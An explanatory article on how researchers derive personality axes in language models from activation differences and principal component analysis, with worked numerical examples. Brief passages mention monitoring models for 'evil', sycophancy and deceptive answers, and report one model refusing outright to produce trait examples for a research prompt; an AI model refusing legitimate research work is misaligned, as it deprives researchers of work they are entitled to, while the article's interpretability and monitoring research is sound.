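# Personality axes found by principal component analysis of language model activations

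## What a personality axis in a language model is

A personality axis in a language model is a direction in the model's internal activity along which different character traits lie far apart. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to show 240 traits, one at a time, and computed a list of numbers for each trait from the model's activity. The lists differ most along an axis that runs from traits such as diplomatic and supportive to traits such as petty and bitter. Lu and colleagues labelled this axis "agreeable to antagonistic".

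In psychology, agreeableness is one of five standard dimensions of human personality. The axis with that label, however, was calculated from the model's activations, without questionnaires or human subjects. People chose the label afterwards by looking at where different traits fell along the axis.

### Activations and directions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

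The models in this research are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer passes a list of numbers up through the layers. The list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in the small Llama 3 8B. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the network converts it into probabilities for the next token. Here, "activation" means the list for one token at one layer.

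A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Ordinary geometry still works in this space. Subtracting one point from another gives an arrow, and two arrows can point the same way, opposite ways or at right angles. A direction is an arrow along which some property of the text or the character varies. An activation's position along a direction is called its projection. It is computed with the dot product, which multiplies the activation and the direction number by number and adds up the products.

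The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream. Nothing in the design of a transformer guarantees this, so the support for it is empirical. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties that earlier researchers had located as directions. The hypothesis needs testing for each trait, because subtracting one average activation from another always produces a vector, whether or not the network represents the trait as a direction.

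### Personas and the default Assistant

A chat model can write as many different characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes this ability to how developers train the model. During pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of which consists of people talking, arguing and telling stories. Predicting what a given speaker will write next requires some representation of what that speaker is like, so the network learns to represent many characters. During post-training, developers adjust the network to make its replies to users more helpful and accurate. According to the paper, this refines one of those characters, the Assistant.

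A persona is the character a model is speaking as, whether the Assistant or a role that a user has requested. The default Assistant is the persona that appears when nobody asks for another. Lu and colleagues recorded it by asking their models questions with no instructions, or with generic ones such as "Respond as yourself".

Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the network that generates it. They are comfortable ascribing beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but are much more cautious about ascribing them to the network. They are unsure how complete their account is, but the distinction helps in interpreting a personality axis. Llama's first trait axis runs between characters that the network can portray. "Petty" marks the region where the activations lie when the model is instructed to write like a petty person, which does not mean that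 Llama itself is petty.

### From one trait to a few axes

To find the trait vector for "petty", for example, the researchers write instructions that tell the model to be petty and matching instructions that tell it to be the opposite. They ask the model questions under both sets of instructions and record its activations while it answers. The trait vector is the difference between the average activations for the petty answers and the average for the opposite answers.

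The subtraction removes most of what the two sets of answers share, such as the topic of the questions and basic English grammar, and leaves what differs between them. That may include more than pettiness. If the petty answers are also shorter, the vector will contain some trace of length too.

Repeating this for 240 traits gives 240 trait vectors, many of which partly overlap. A model told to be diplomatic, for example, writes much the same sort of answer as one told to be supportive. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction along which the trait vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trait vectors overlap enough that the first seven components account for 70 per cent of the variation among them. The first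 component is the agreeable-to-antagonistic axis.

Principal component analysis returns unnamed directions. Lu and colleagues labelled each component by inspecting the traits whose vectors pointed most nearly towards each end and choosing a label that seemed to fit. At one end of Llama's first component were diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic and earnest, and at the other were flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty and bitter. "Agreeable to antagonistic" is a fair label for that component, but "composed to impulsive" would also have been defensible. The first components of the two other models in the study resemble Llama's, and Lu and colleagues labelled them "regulated to reactive".

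### The Big Five

The Big Five, the standard description of human personality, consists of five broad dimensions. Four of them are extraversion (talkative or silent), agreeableness (good-natured or irritable), conscientiousness (responsible or undependable) and emotional stability (calm or anxious), which many psychologists reverse and call neuroticism. The adjectives describe the two ends of each dimension and come from scales reproduced in *Big-Five Model* (Johnson, 2017). The fifth dimension is called openness or intellect, and Macmillan's textbook table *The Big Five Personality Trait Dimensions* contrasts imaginative people with practical ones. "Big" refers to the breadth of the dimensions. Each summarises many narrower characteristics (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008, *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*), so the scheme does not reduce personality to five traits.

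The five dimensions came from correlations among ratings of people. In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell asked acquaintances of 100 adults to rate them on 171 clusters of trait words, then computed how closely each pair of ratings went together. Raters who considered a person talkative tended to consider the same person enthusiastic. Factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, sorts such correlations into groups of traits that rise and fall together. Cattell found twelve factors. In 1961 two US Air Force researchers, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, reanalyzed some of his data and several newer samples, and found the same five factors in all eight data sets. Lewis Goldberg later recovered the five without relying on Cattell's short word list, using people's ratings of themselves on 1,710 adjectives.

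### How the method came about

The search for personality axes in language models grew out of attempts to control what models write. Researchers on image generators had already found that they could shift a picture towards a smile by moving its internal representation in a suitable direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did something similar for text in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model continued some other text. This kind of intervention is called steering. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model produced an insult, while the steered model produced a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, built in a similar way, raised the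 share of GPT-2-XL's continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent at the most effective layer.

Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, applied the subtraction to 179 personality trait terms in Llama 3 8B and examined how the resulting vectors lie relative to one another. They recorded activations at layer 18, which had the most influence on how personality was expressed in their trials. Their vectors differ slightly from the ones described above because they subtracted the activations for neutral prompts rather than those for the opposite trait.

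The first principal component of these vectors ran from neglectful, uninterested and apathetic to planner, visionary pragmatist and strategic thinker. The second ran from amiable and outgoing to unsympathetic and loner. Allbert and colleagues built a chat interface where users could compose a personality by adjusting the weight of each component, but kept it private for safety reasons.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated the construction of trait vectors. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model generates the contrasting prompts. The work focused on three traits that developers want to keep out of their products: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts. It covered how to detect and suppress each trait, but not how a large vocabulary of traits might be arranged.

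In January 2026, Lu and colleagues studied the arrangement of traits using the automated approach on a much larger list of 240. They also mapped 275 roles, including consultant, hermit and ghost, and did both in three models from different developers. From the map of roles, they identified the Assistant Axis of their title, the direction from the average role-played persona to the default Assistant.

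### Reading, steering and measuring

Someone who says that a model "has an agreeableness axis" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that one can read the trait from the activations. To test it, a researcher projects new activations onto the direction and checks whether the projection tracks the strength of the trait in the text. Anthropic reports that, even before the reply began, activations moved along its "evil" vector on prompts that led to evil replies. This is useful for monitoring a model, but it is only a correlation. The projection could track the trait even if the network's later layers did not use that direction.

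Steering tests the stronger claim that moving along the direction changes behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers added the "evil" vector during generation, the model started to talk about unethical acts. This is evidence of cause and effect, but only for that vector at the strengths they tried. Allbert and colleagues found that their method worked only within a narrow range of strengths, with little change in behaviour below it and nonsense text above it. A principal component is a statistical summary of many trait vectors and doesn't come from prompting a model for one trait, so a successful experiment with the "petty" vector does not show what steering along the whole agreeable-to-antagonistic axis would do.

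Neither kind of test shows that the axis measures what a human personality test measures. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how easy it is to assume that it does. The method builds one direction for each of the Big Five by contrasting prompts for the positive and negative forms of the trait, then estimates a model's personality from projections onto these directions. The extraversion direction is named after the prompts that produced it. If the scores behave sensibly, they show only that the activations can be used to distinguish extraverted writing from introverted writing.

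Going further requires data from people. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared 385 trait directions in a small Qwen model with millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. They say these ratings capture people's shared impressions of personality, not the characters' true dispositions.

The Big Five summarise differences between people, whereas Llama's first axis, which Lu and colleagues called "agreeable to antagonistic", summarises differences between 240 sets of instructions given to a single network. The traits also group differently. "Conscientious" is among the five traits closest to the agreeable pole, and "impulsive" is among the five closest to the antagonistic pole. In the Big Five, both words belong to conscientiousness, a separate factor from agreeableness, so Llama's axis appears to combine two of the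 human dimensions.

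## From prompts to trait vectors

Researchers calculate personality axes from trait vectors, so a flaw in the vectors carries over into the axes. The usual method for making a trait vector comes from *Persona vectors*, a paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues that Anthropic published in 2025. One language model writes opposed prompts for another, the target model.

Empathy is a convenient trait to follow through the procedure because *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used it as the worked example and printed the prompts. The researchers were building a tool to show chatbot designers what personality their instructions would produce, and they worked with Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta.

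### A vector for empathy, step by step

The first step is to write pairs of opposing system prompts, the instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation starts. Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, write five pairs. In the pair they print, the positive prompt is an instruction to respond "with compassion and genuine care", and the negative prompt is an instruction to respond "with detachment, focusing only on facts" and to treat the person's emotional state as irrelevant.

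Claude Haiku also wrote 40 questions, including "A close friend just lost their job unexpectedly. How would you support them?" The model can answer this warmly or coldly, and the question doesn't mention empathy. If it did, the cold answers would tend to discuss empathy too, which would weaken their contrast with the warm ones.

Llama then answered all 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 400 answers. Because models don't always follow instructions, Karny and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score each answer for empathy from 0 to 100. They kept answers to positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to negative prompts that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the same method but also has the judge model score coherence, and drops answers that score below 50 on it. Without that check, a garbled answer could enter the average if it sounded kind.

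The rest is arithmetic. At any given layer, an answer has one activation for each of its tokens. Karny and colleagues averaged these into a single list of numbers per answer, then averaged the lists for all the empathetic answers, did the same for the cold ones, and subtracted. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the calculation as follows:

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

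Here $t$ is the trait, $\ell$ is the layer, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of answer $x$. $D_t^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $D_t^-$ is the set that show the opposite, and the vertical bars mean the number of answers in a set. The vector $v_{t,\ell}$ is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the activations averaged (4, 1, 7) for empathetic answers and (1, 1, 9) for cold ones. Subtracting the cold average from the empathetic one would give the empathy vector, (3, 0, −2). Its second entry is zero because the two averages have the same second number. A real vector has thousands of entries, and few of them will cancel exactly.

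Researchers differ in which tokens they record activations from. *Persona Matters* lists three options: the average over the prompt, the last token of the prompt, and the average over the response. It uses the response average, as do Karny and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues. Activations at the last prompt token show the network's state just before it starts to answer. The response average covers the whole answer, so it also reflects the particular words the model happened to choose.

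The difference between warm and cold answers may point in different directions for different prompts. For example, answers about a lost job may differ in one direction and answers about a bereavement in another, in which case the average describes neither. One can check for this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used it to compare each individual difference with the final vector, and found that vectors with a higher average similarity changed the model's behaviour more reliably. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes a related check, which compares the distance between the warm and cold averages with the scatter of the answers around them.

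### 240 traits and 275 roles

Lu and colleagues applied the procedure to their 240 traits in Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. They compiled the list with Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five pairs of system prompts for each trait. The template they gave Claude includes an example for "impolite", with a positive prompt for "impolite or harsh" responses and a negative prompt for polite and respectful ones.

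The paper reports 2,400 responses "for each of the positive- and negatively-elicited traits", which sounds like 2,400 per side. However, the main experiment uses 240 questions, and five prompts times 240 questions gives 1,200 responses per side, or 2,400 in total. It seems more likely to me that the intended figure is 1,200 per side.

 The larger one would need questions or repeats that the paper does not mention.

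GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses from 0 to 100. Lu and colleagues kept a trait if at least ten "system prompt pairs" differed by 50 points or more. Each trait has only five written pairs, so the term presumably refers to pairs of responses, one to a positive prompt and one to its negative counterpart. If so, a trait needed only ten of 1,200 pairs to pass, less than 1 per cent, and could do so even if the model ignored its instructions most of the time. The filter seems to have removed almost no traits, since the later analysis has 240 components for Llama and Qwen, one per trait, and 239 for Gemma.

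For the traits that passed, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all response tokens and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. They don't make clear whether they kept weak responses in the averages. Keeping them would probably shorten a vector more than it would change its direction, since a model that ignores its instructions writes much the same answer under both prompts.

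The procedure for roles differs because a role such as "ghost" has no obvious opposite to use in a negative prompt. Lu and colleagues therefore wrote only positive prompts, five for each of 275 roles. They paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gives 1,200 responses per role and 330,000 per model.

A role vector is the average activation over the responses that passed the judge, so it still contains everything that the responses have in common across roles. Lu and colleagues removed this shared part later by subtracting the average of all the role vectors. This works because every role answered the same questions. If the ghost had answered questions about death and the consultant questions about budgets, the vectors would also have contained the difference in topic.

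The judge used a different scale for roles, from 0 to 3. A refusal scores 0. A response scores 1 if the model declines to be the character but offers to help with related tasks, 2 if it identifies as an AI while showing some attributes of the role, and 3 if it plays the role fully, for example by never mentioning that it is an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the groups scoring 2 and 3 separately, and kept a group if it contained at least ten responses. The role "robot" could therefore produce two vectors, "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Each of the three models had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

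### Adjectives, antonyms and PCA within one trait

In *Shaping Personality of Large Language Models*, Huang, Saxena and Zhao (2025) started from single words instead of written instructions. They took adjectives that psychologists associate with each of the Big Five traits and paired them with their antonyms. They then told Mistral 7B, a model with 32 layers, to complete a sentence while acting like an extremely friendly person or an extremely unfriendly one. Using 582 sentence openings gave them 582 differences between friendly and unfriendly activations.

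Huang and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences instead of averaging them, and kept the first component as the vector for "friendly". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the same technique for concepts in general and calls the component a "reading direction". To get a vector for a whole Big Five trait, Huang and colleagues then averaged the vectors of its adjectives. The results were uneven, and adding the openness vector hardly changed the model's openness score on a questionnaire.

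When the differences mostly point the same way, PCA and averaging should give similar vectors, but PCA needs more care. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of the data, which here is the difference between friendly and unfriendly that the researcher wants to find. An implementation therefore has to skip that step or work around it, for instance by reversing the sign of a random half of the differences. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which end is friendly.

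This use of PCA differs from the one that produces personality axes. Huang and colleagues applied PCA to 582 differences for one pair of adjectives to get a single vector, for friendliness. Lu and colleagues applied it to 240 finished trait vectors and got axes along which the traits vary. Unlike those axes, the friendliness vector has a name from the start, because the researchers chose the words in the prompts.

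Methods also differ in the text that the model processes. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) replaces role-play with 200 pairs of ready-made sentences for each Big Five trait, with one sentence in each pair from the high end of the trait and one from the low end. Geng and colleagues based their trait directions on fictional characters.

### Refusals and bad acting

All of these methods need text that shows the trait, and models sometimes refuse to write it. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the model refused to write any positive examples, so $D_t^+$ was empty and its average could not be computed.

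Partial refusal is harder to notice than a total failure like that. For example, a model might agree to be cruel about a colleague's haircut but not about a bereavement. After filtering, the cruel answers would come mostly from trivial questions, while the kind answers would come from all of them. The topics would no longer cancel in the subtraction, and the "cruel" vector would partly encode triviality. Researchers can avoid this by dropping both answers to a question whenever either one fails.

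Models that do agree to play unpleasant characters often play them badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a range of chat models play 800 fictional characters, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. Language models then deducted points for each inconsistency with the character's profile. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so selfishness alone was enough to lower the scores. The models did worst on traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", where they often substituted open aggression for scheming.

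A model's limited ability to play different characters is a serious problem for a map of traits. If the model plays manipulative, deceitful and cruel characters as the same angry person, the vectors for those traits will nearly coincide, even if it represents the traits differently when it processes a novel. The map would then show one broad antagonistic region, whereas a model better at role-play would have produced several.

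Personality tests given to language models show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports that Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating attitude to others) and psychopathy have a correlation of 0.31 in people and 0.90 in models, while Machiavellianism and narcissism have a correlation of 0.25 in people and 0.97 in models. Because these correlations come from test scores rather than activations, they don't show that the trait vectors coincide, but they do suggest that models' answers distinguish less between unpleasant traits than people's answers do. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that both positive and negative correlations between personality traits in general are stronger in models than in humans.

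Pleasant traits can be exaggerated too. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of language models that simulate members of demographic groups, defines caricature as an exaggerated narrative of the persona rather than a meaningful response to the topic. An "extremely friendly person" who responds to every sentence opening with delight would fit that definition. A vector computed from such answers describes a stereotype of friendliness and might not match how the model represents someone who is merely pleasant.

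Empathy poses the opposite problem, because chat models show it by default. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b both scored high on empathy without steering. Prompting for empathy therefore changes little, and most of the difference must come from prompting for coldness. The resulting vector runs roughly from a cold character to the ordinary Assistant. A vector for "petty" would run roughly from the ordinary Assistant to a petty character.

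### Length, vocabulary and context

The two sets of answers can differ in ways that have little to do with the trait. In the sample extraversion prompts from *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), the positive prompt asks for "a lively and sociable tone" and the negative one for a "calm and concise manner". Introverts aren't necessarily concise, but a model following these prompts will presumably write shorter introverted answers. The empathy prompts have a similar flaw, because "focusing only on facts" is an instruction about content, and plenty of empathetic people give factual advice.

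Averaging over tokens only partly removes the effect of answer length. It stops longer answers from counting for more just because they have more tokens, but longer answers also differ in content, and their lists, examples and closing summaries affect the average.

*Persona Non Grata* deals with this by matching its sentence pairs for length, topic and syntax. That is feasible with prepared sentences but much harder when the model writes freely. Matching lengths exactly would also remove some of the trait when measuring extraversion, because talkativeness is part of what people mean by the term.

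Balancing the data does not always work either. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) extracted vectors from multiple-choice questions and randomised whether A or B stood for the desired behaviour. The vectors' effect still depended on which letter stood for that behaviour. For some behaviours, such incidental factors explained much of the variation in how well steering worked. Open-ended answers have no answer letters, but they have many other regularities that nobody has thought to randomise.

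Context complicates this further. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the same personality instruction gave different impressions of the Big Five traits depending on the role and speaking style paired with it. An empathy vector taken from answers in the model's ordinary voice may therefore poorly describe empathy when the model plays a drill sergeant.

### The judge's idea of the trait

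The judge can detect when a model fails to follow its instructions, but not when those instructions misdescribe the trait. Lu and colleagues use a template to instruct Claude to write the prompts, questions and scoring instructions together, with a consistent understanding of the trait. GPT-4.1-mini then scores the answers by Claude's definition. If Claude defined empathy only in terms of emotional language, an answer that expressed no sympathy but offered to spend the weekend fixing a friend's CV would get a low score, although many people would be grateful for it.

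Some evidence suggests that the choice of models for writing prompts and scoring answers matters little. Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the same answers from a third model for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The two sets of scores showed similar patterns, and Chen's team had already checked GPT-4.1-mini against human ratings. *PERSONA* (2026) varied the model that writes the prompts and measured how well the resulting vectors controlled Llama 3 8B. Larger prompt-writing models improved the results only slightly.

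Neither result is conclusive for a list of 240 traits. Evil and sycophancy are fairly easy to recognise, but "visceral" and "structuralist", both on Lu and colleagues' list, are far more open to the judge's interpretation. Two language models may also agree because they learned from similar text. Two different vectors can control behaviour equally well, so similar scores in *PERSONA* do not show that the prompt writers produced the same direction.

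### Which layer to record

The formula gives a separate vector for every layer, and the researcher has to choose one. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer of each model, and Huang and colleagues used layer 15 of 32.

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where personas differ most. They gave three models, each with 32 layers, statements that matched or failed to match 14 personas, including the Big Five traits, several political positions and several ethical theories. For extraversion, one matching statement was "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks", and one non-matching statement was "I am quiet and don't socialize much". They recorded the activation at the last token of each statement, reduced the activations to their principal components, and measured how far apart the matching and non-matching statements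 lay. Large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers.

For agreeableness in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from 0.4 near the start of the network to 27.6 at the last layer. The residual stream is a running sum, so distances can grow simply because the numbers in it get larger. The silhouette score is a better guide because it compares the distances within each group to the distances between the groups and does not depend on the overall scale. It is close to 0 when the groups overlap and close to 1 when they are well separated. It rose from 0.50 to 0.79, so the separation did improve with depth. But the groups were already partly separated near the start, where the separation may owe more to the wording of the statements than to any representation of character.

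Other studies put the important layers earlier. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about personality a classifier could extract at each layer. In most models, this rose quickly between about layers 5 and 12 and then levelled off. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared the activations of models trained to have different personalities. The activations grew steadily less similar with depth, and some of the larger drops in similarity came after layer 16.

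These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A classifier can detect a small but consistent difference, while Cintas and colleagues looked for differences large enough to dominate the main components. A classifier could therefore detect a trait by layer 12 even if the trait became prominent only by layer 25. Cintas and colleagues also had models read short statements written by someone else, whereas the vectors behind the personality axes come from models writing in character.

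The final layers are not necessarily the best choice, even if traits are most distinct there. The network is about to turn the activation into a prediction of the next token, so part of the separation may reflect word choice. An intervention there also has few layers left to influence. Zeng and colleagues compared the effects of adding trait vectors at several layers. Middle-to-late layers worked best, most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. They concluded that no single layer is best for every model.

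## From trait vectors to principal components

The trait vectors, one per trait and all from the same layer, form a cloud of points in activation space. Geng and colleagues analysed 385 points in 3,584 dimensions. That is too many dimensions to picture, but the arithmetic of PCA is the same in two dimensions and short enough to do by hand.

### The calculation

The researcher first stacks the trait vectors into a matrix $X$, with one row for each trait and one column for each number in an activation. Geng and colleagues' matrix has 385 rows and 3,584 columns.

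The next step is centring, which means subtracting the average vector from every row. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which uses role vectors to detect deceptive and sycophantic answers, follows Lu and colleagues in doing this. In the notation of this section, the step is

$$\tilde v_i = v_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for trait $i$ and $n$ is the number of vectors. Centring moves the middle of the cloud to the origin, so that the remaining steps measure spread around the average vector instead of distance from zero.

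A standard algorithm called singular value decomposition then splits the centred matrix into three parts. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, write it as

$$\tilde X = U \Sigma W^{\top}$$

The columns of $W$ are the principal components. Each is a vector of length 1 in activation space, and the first points in the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. $\Sigma$ contains a singular value $\sigma_k$ for each component, which grows with the spread along that component. $U$ records where the traits lie relative to one another.

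A trait's score on a component is its projection, the dot product $\tilde v_i \cdot w_k$. The share of variance that component $k$ explains is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

because $\sigma_k^2$ equals the sum of the squared scores on that component. The course notes in DS100's *PCA II* divide each $\sigma_k^2$ by the number of rows to get a variance, but this divisor cancels when one takes the share.

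Course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, describe the first few components in an equivalent way, as spanning the flat surface that passes closest to the points. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point's squared distance from the origin equals its squared distance along a line through the origin plus its squared distance from that line. Since the total is fixed, the line along which the points spread out most is also the line closest to them. A handful of scores can therefore replace the 3,584 numbers for each trait with the smallest loss possible for that number of scores.

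Principal component analysis weights each vector by the square of its length, so a vector twice as long as another contributes four times as much. If a model acts "bitter" strongly and "pensive" weakly, "bitter" will have more influence on where the axes lie. Researchers could prevent this by rescaling all the vectors to the same length, but Lu and colleagues mention only subtracting the mean.

### A worked example

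Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and four traits had these invented vectors: diplomatic (3, 1), earnest (3, −1), petty (−3, 1) and bitter (−3, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so centring leaves them unchanged.

The squared horizontal positions add up to 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36, and the squared vertical positions add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Multiplying each trait's two numbers together and adding the products gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 0, so the points do not tend to rise or fall from left to right, and they are more spread out along a horizontal line than along any sloping one. The first component is therefore horizontal. Its singular value is 6, the square root of 36, and it explains 36/40, or 90 per cent, of the variance. The second component is vertical and explains the other 10 per cent.

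The traits "diplomatic" and "earnest" score 3 on the first component, while "petty" and "bitter" score −3, so a researcher might well name the component "agreeable to antagonistic".

### How the trait list decides the order

Adding two traits to the list, poetic at (0, 4) and literal at (0, −4), leaves the horizontal total at 36 and raises the vertical total to 4 + 16 + 16 = 36. The cloud is now equally spread out in every direction, so it has no unique first component. The software will still return one, but which direction it returns depends on details such as rounding.

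Adding dramatic at (0, 4) and detached at (0, −4) breaks the tie. The vertical total rises to 68, so the first component is now vertical, running from literal and detached to poetic and dramatic. It explains 68/104, or about 65 per cent, of the variance. The agreeable-to-antagonistic direction becomes the second component and explains the other 35 per cent.

Only the list of words has changed. The model is the same, and diplomatic, earnest, petty and bitter have the same vectors and the same positions along the horizontal line as before. A claim such as "agreeableness is the main dimension of this model's personality space" therefore depends partly on which words the researchers included, and how many of each kind.

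This also happens with real models. Qin and colleagues listed 75 roles at five social scales, from individuals to nations and international bodies. The roles include a worried parent, a community organiser, a hospital administrator, a central bank governor and the president of the World Bank. They asked the same 240 questions as Lu and colleagues, averaged the activations over each response in the same way, and applied PCA to the 75 role vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the first component ran from small-scale roles to large-scale ones and explained 52.6 per cent of the variance.

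In Lu and colleagues' role data, the first component separates roles resembling the Assistant from fantastical and theatrical ones. To compare the two kinds of axis, Qin and colleagues computed a direction from the average small-scale role to the average large-scale role. This direction nearly coincided with their first component, but its cosine similarity with the Assistant direction was only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B.

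Both teams also studied Qwen 3 32B at the middle layer and still found different first components, so the change of model doesn't explain the difference. With Lu and colleagues' 275 roles, the first component runs from bohemian and trickster to evaluator and analyst. Qin and colleagues used 75 roles, and their first component runs from parents to presidents and explains 46 per cent of the variance. The teams' prompts also differ, but the role lists are the obvious explanation. Qin and colleagues chose 15 roles at each of the five social scales and included no ghosts or tricksters.

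They call social scale a "representational primitive". Their results show that the models distinguish roles by scale, but the size of the first component is weak support for calling it a primitive, because a list built around scale was likely to produce a large component for it.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses a third list of personas, which includes cultural identities and writing styles, and gets different components again. Its second component runs between Chinese and Indian culture, and its third between writing with emoji and writing in capitals. PCA picks out the directions along which the personas vary most, even when few people would call the difference one of personality, as with writing in capitals.

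Psychologists have the same problem with rating scales. They usually take trait words from the whole vocabulary of a language, as Goldberg did with his 1,710 adjectives, so that the number of words for a quality at least reflects how people talk. Lu and colleagues used Claude to compile their traits, aiming for a wide range. They acknowledge that their set of characters is probably incomplete and suspect it misses some dimensions of persona.

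### Centring and the choice of pole

The list also has a less obvious effect through centring. Each trait vector is the difference between two poles, and someone has to choose which pole to subtract from which. Subtracting flippant from earnest gives the same vector as subtracting earnest from flippant, but with its signs reversed. The choice changes the mean that centring subtracts, even though both vectors contain the same information.

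Reversing one trait's label can turn the first component through a right angle. Consider only two vectors from the example, diplomatic at (3, 1) and earnest at (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is vertical. If we replace earnest with its opposite, flippant, at (−3, 1), the average becomes (0, 1). Subtracting it leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the first component is horizontal.

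Suppose the researchers in the full example had chosen magnanimous and forgiving instead of petty and bitter, and that the new traits' vectors, (3, −1) and (3, 1), are exactly opposite to the ones they replace. All four traits would then have a horizontal position of 3. Centring would subtract that 3 from each, so the component that explained 90 per cent of the variance would disappear.

Without centring, none of this happens. In the two-trait example, the horizontal squares add up to 18 and the vertical squares to 2, whichever way round the second trait is, so the first component stays horizontal. The general reason is visible in the matrix from which PCA gets its directions:

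$$\sum_i \tilde v_i \tilde v_i^{\top} = \sum_i v_i v_i^{\top} - n\,\bar v\,\bar v^{\top}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average vector. Flipping a vector's sign doesn't change the first term on the right, since the two minus signs cancel, but it does change the second, because the average depends on the signs. Without mean subtraction, the second term disappears.

Role vectors still need centring, or the first component would mostly describe what all the responses share. For trait vectors, subtracting one pole from the other already removes most of what they share. A trait vector of zero is also meaningful, since it means the two poles produced the same activations. There is therefore a good case for not centring trait vectors.

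Lu and colleagues say that they subtracted the mean from the role vectors and that they ran PCA on the trait vectors "similarly". They presumably centred both, and according to EPFL's notes, the widely used Python library scikit-learn centres data automatically. Their traits are single words, such as "petty", so choosing a pole also meant choosing a word. Since the list contains both pleasant and unpleasant traits, the problem is probably much milder than in the example with four virtues. The length of the average trait vector would help to settle this, but they don't report it.

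Geng and colleagues write that reversing a pair such as warm–cold only reverses the sign of that trait's position on a component and does not change the geometry. This is exactly true if the vectors are not centred, and very nearly true in their data, where the average vector is only 6.8 per cent as long as a typical trait vector. Centring therefore removes less than half a per cent (0.068²) of the vectors' total squared length.

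The average is short because the trait pairs are not ordered consistently. Some, such as cruel–kind, end with the pleasant pole, and others, such as warm–cold, end with the unpleasant one. If the pleasant pole had always come second, the vectors would have had more in common, and centring would have removed part of the direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant traits.

A simple safeguard is to include every trait twice, once in each direction, so that the average is exactly zero and centring has no effect. Another option is to ignore the vectors' signs when comparing them. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which tracks personas through a model's reasoning, does this by taking the absolute value of the cosine similarity.

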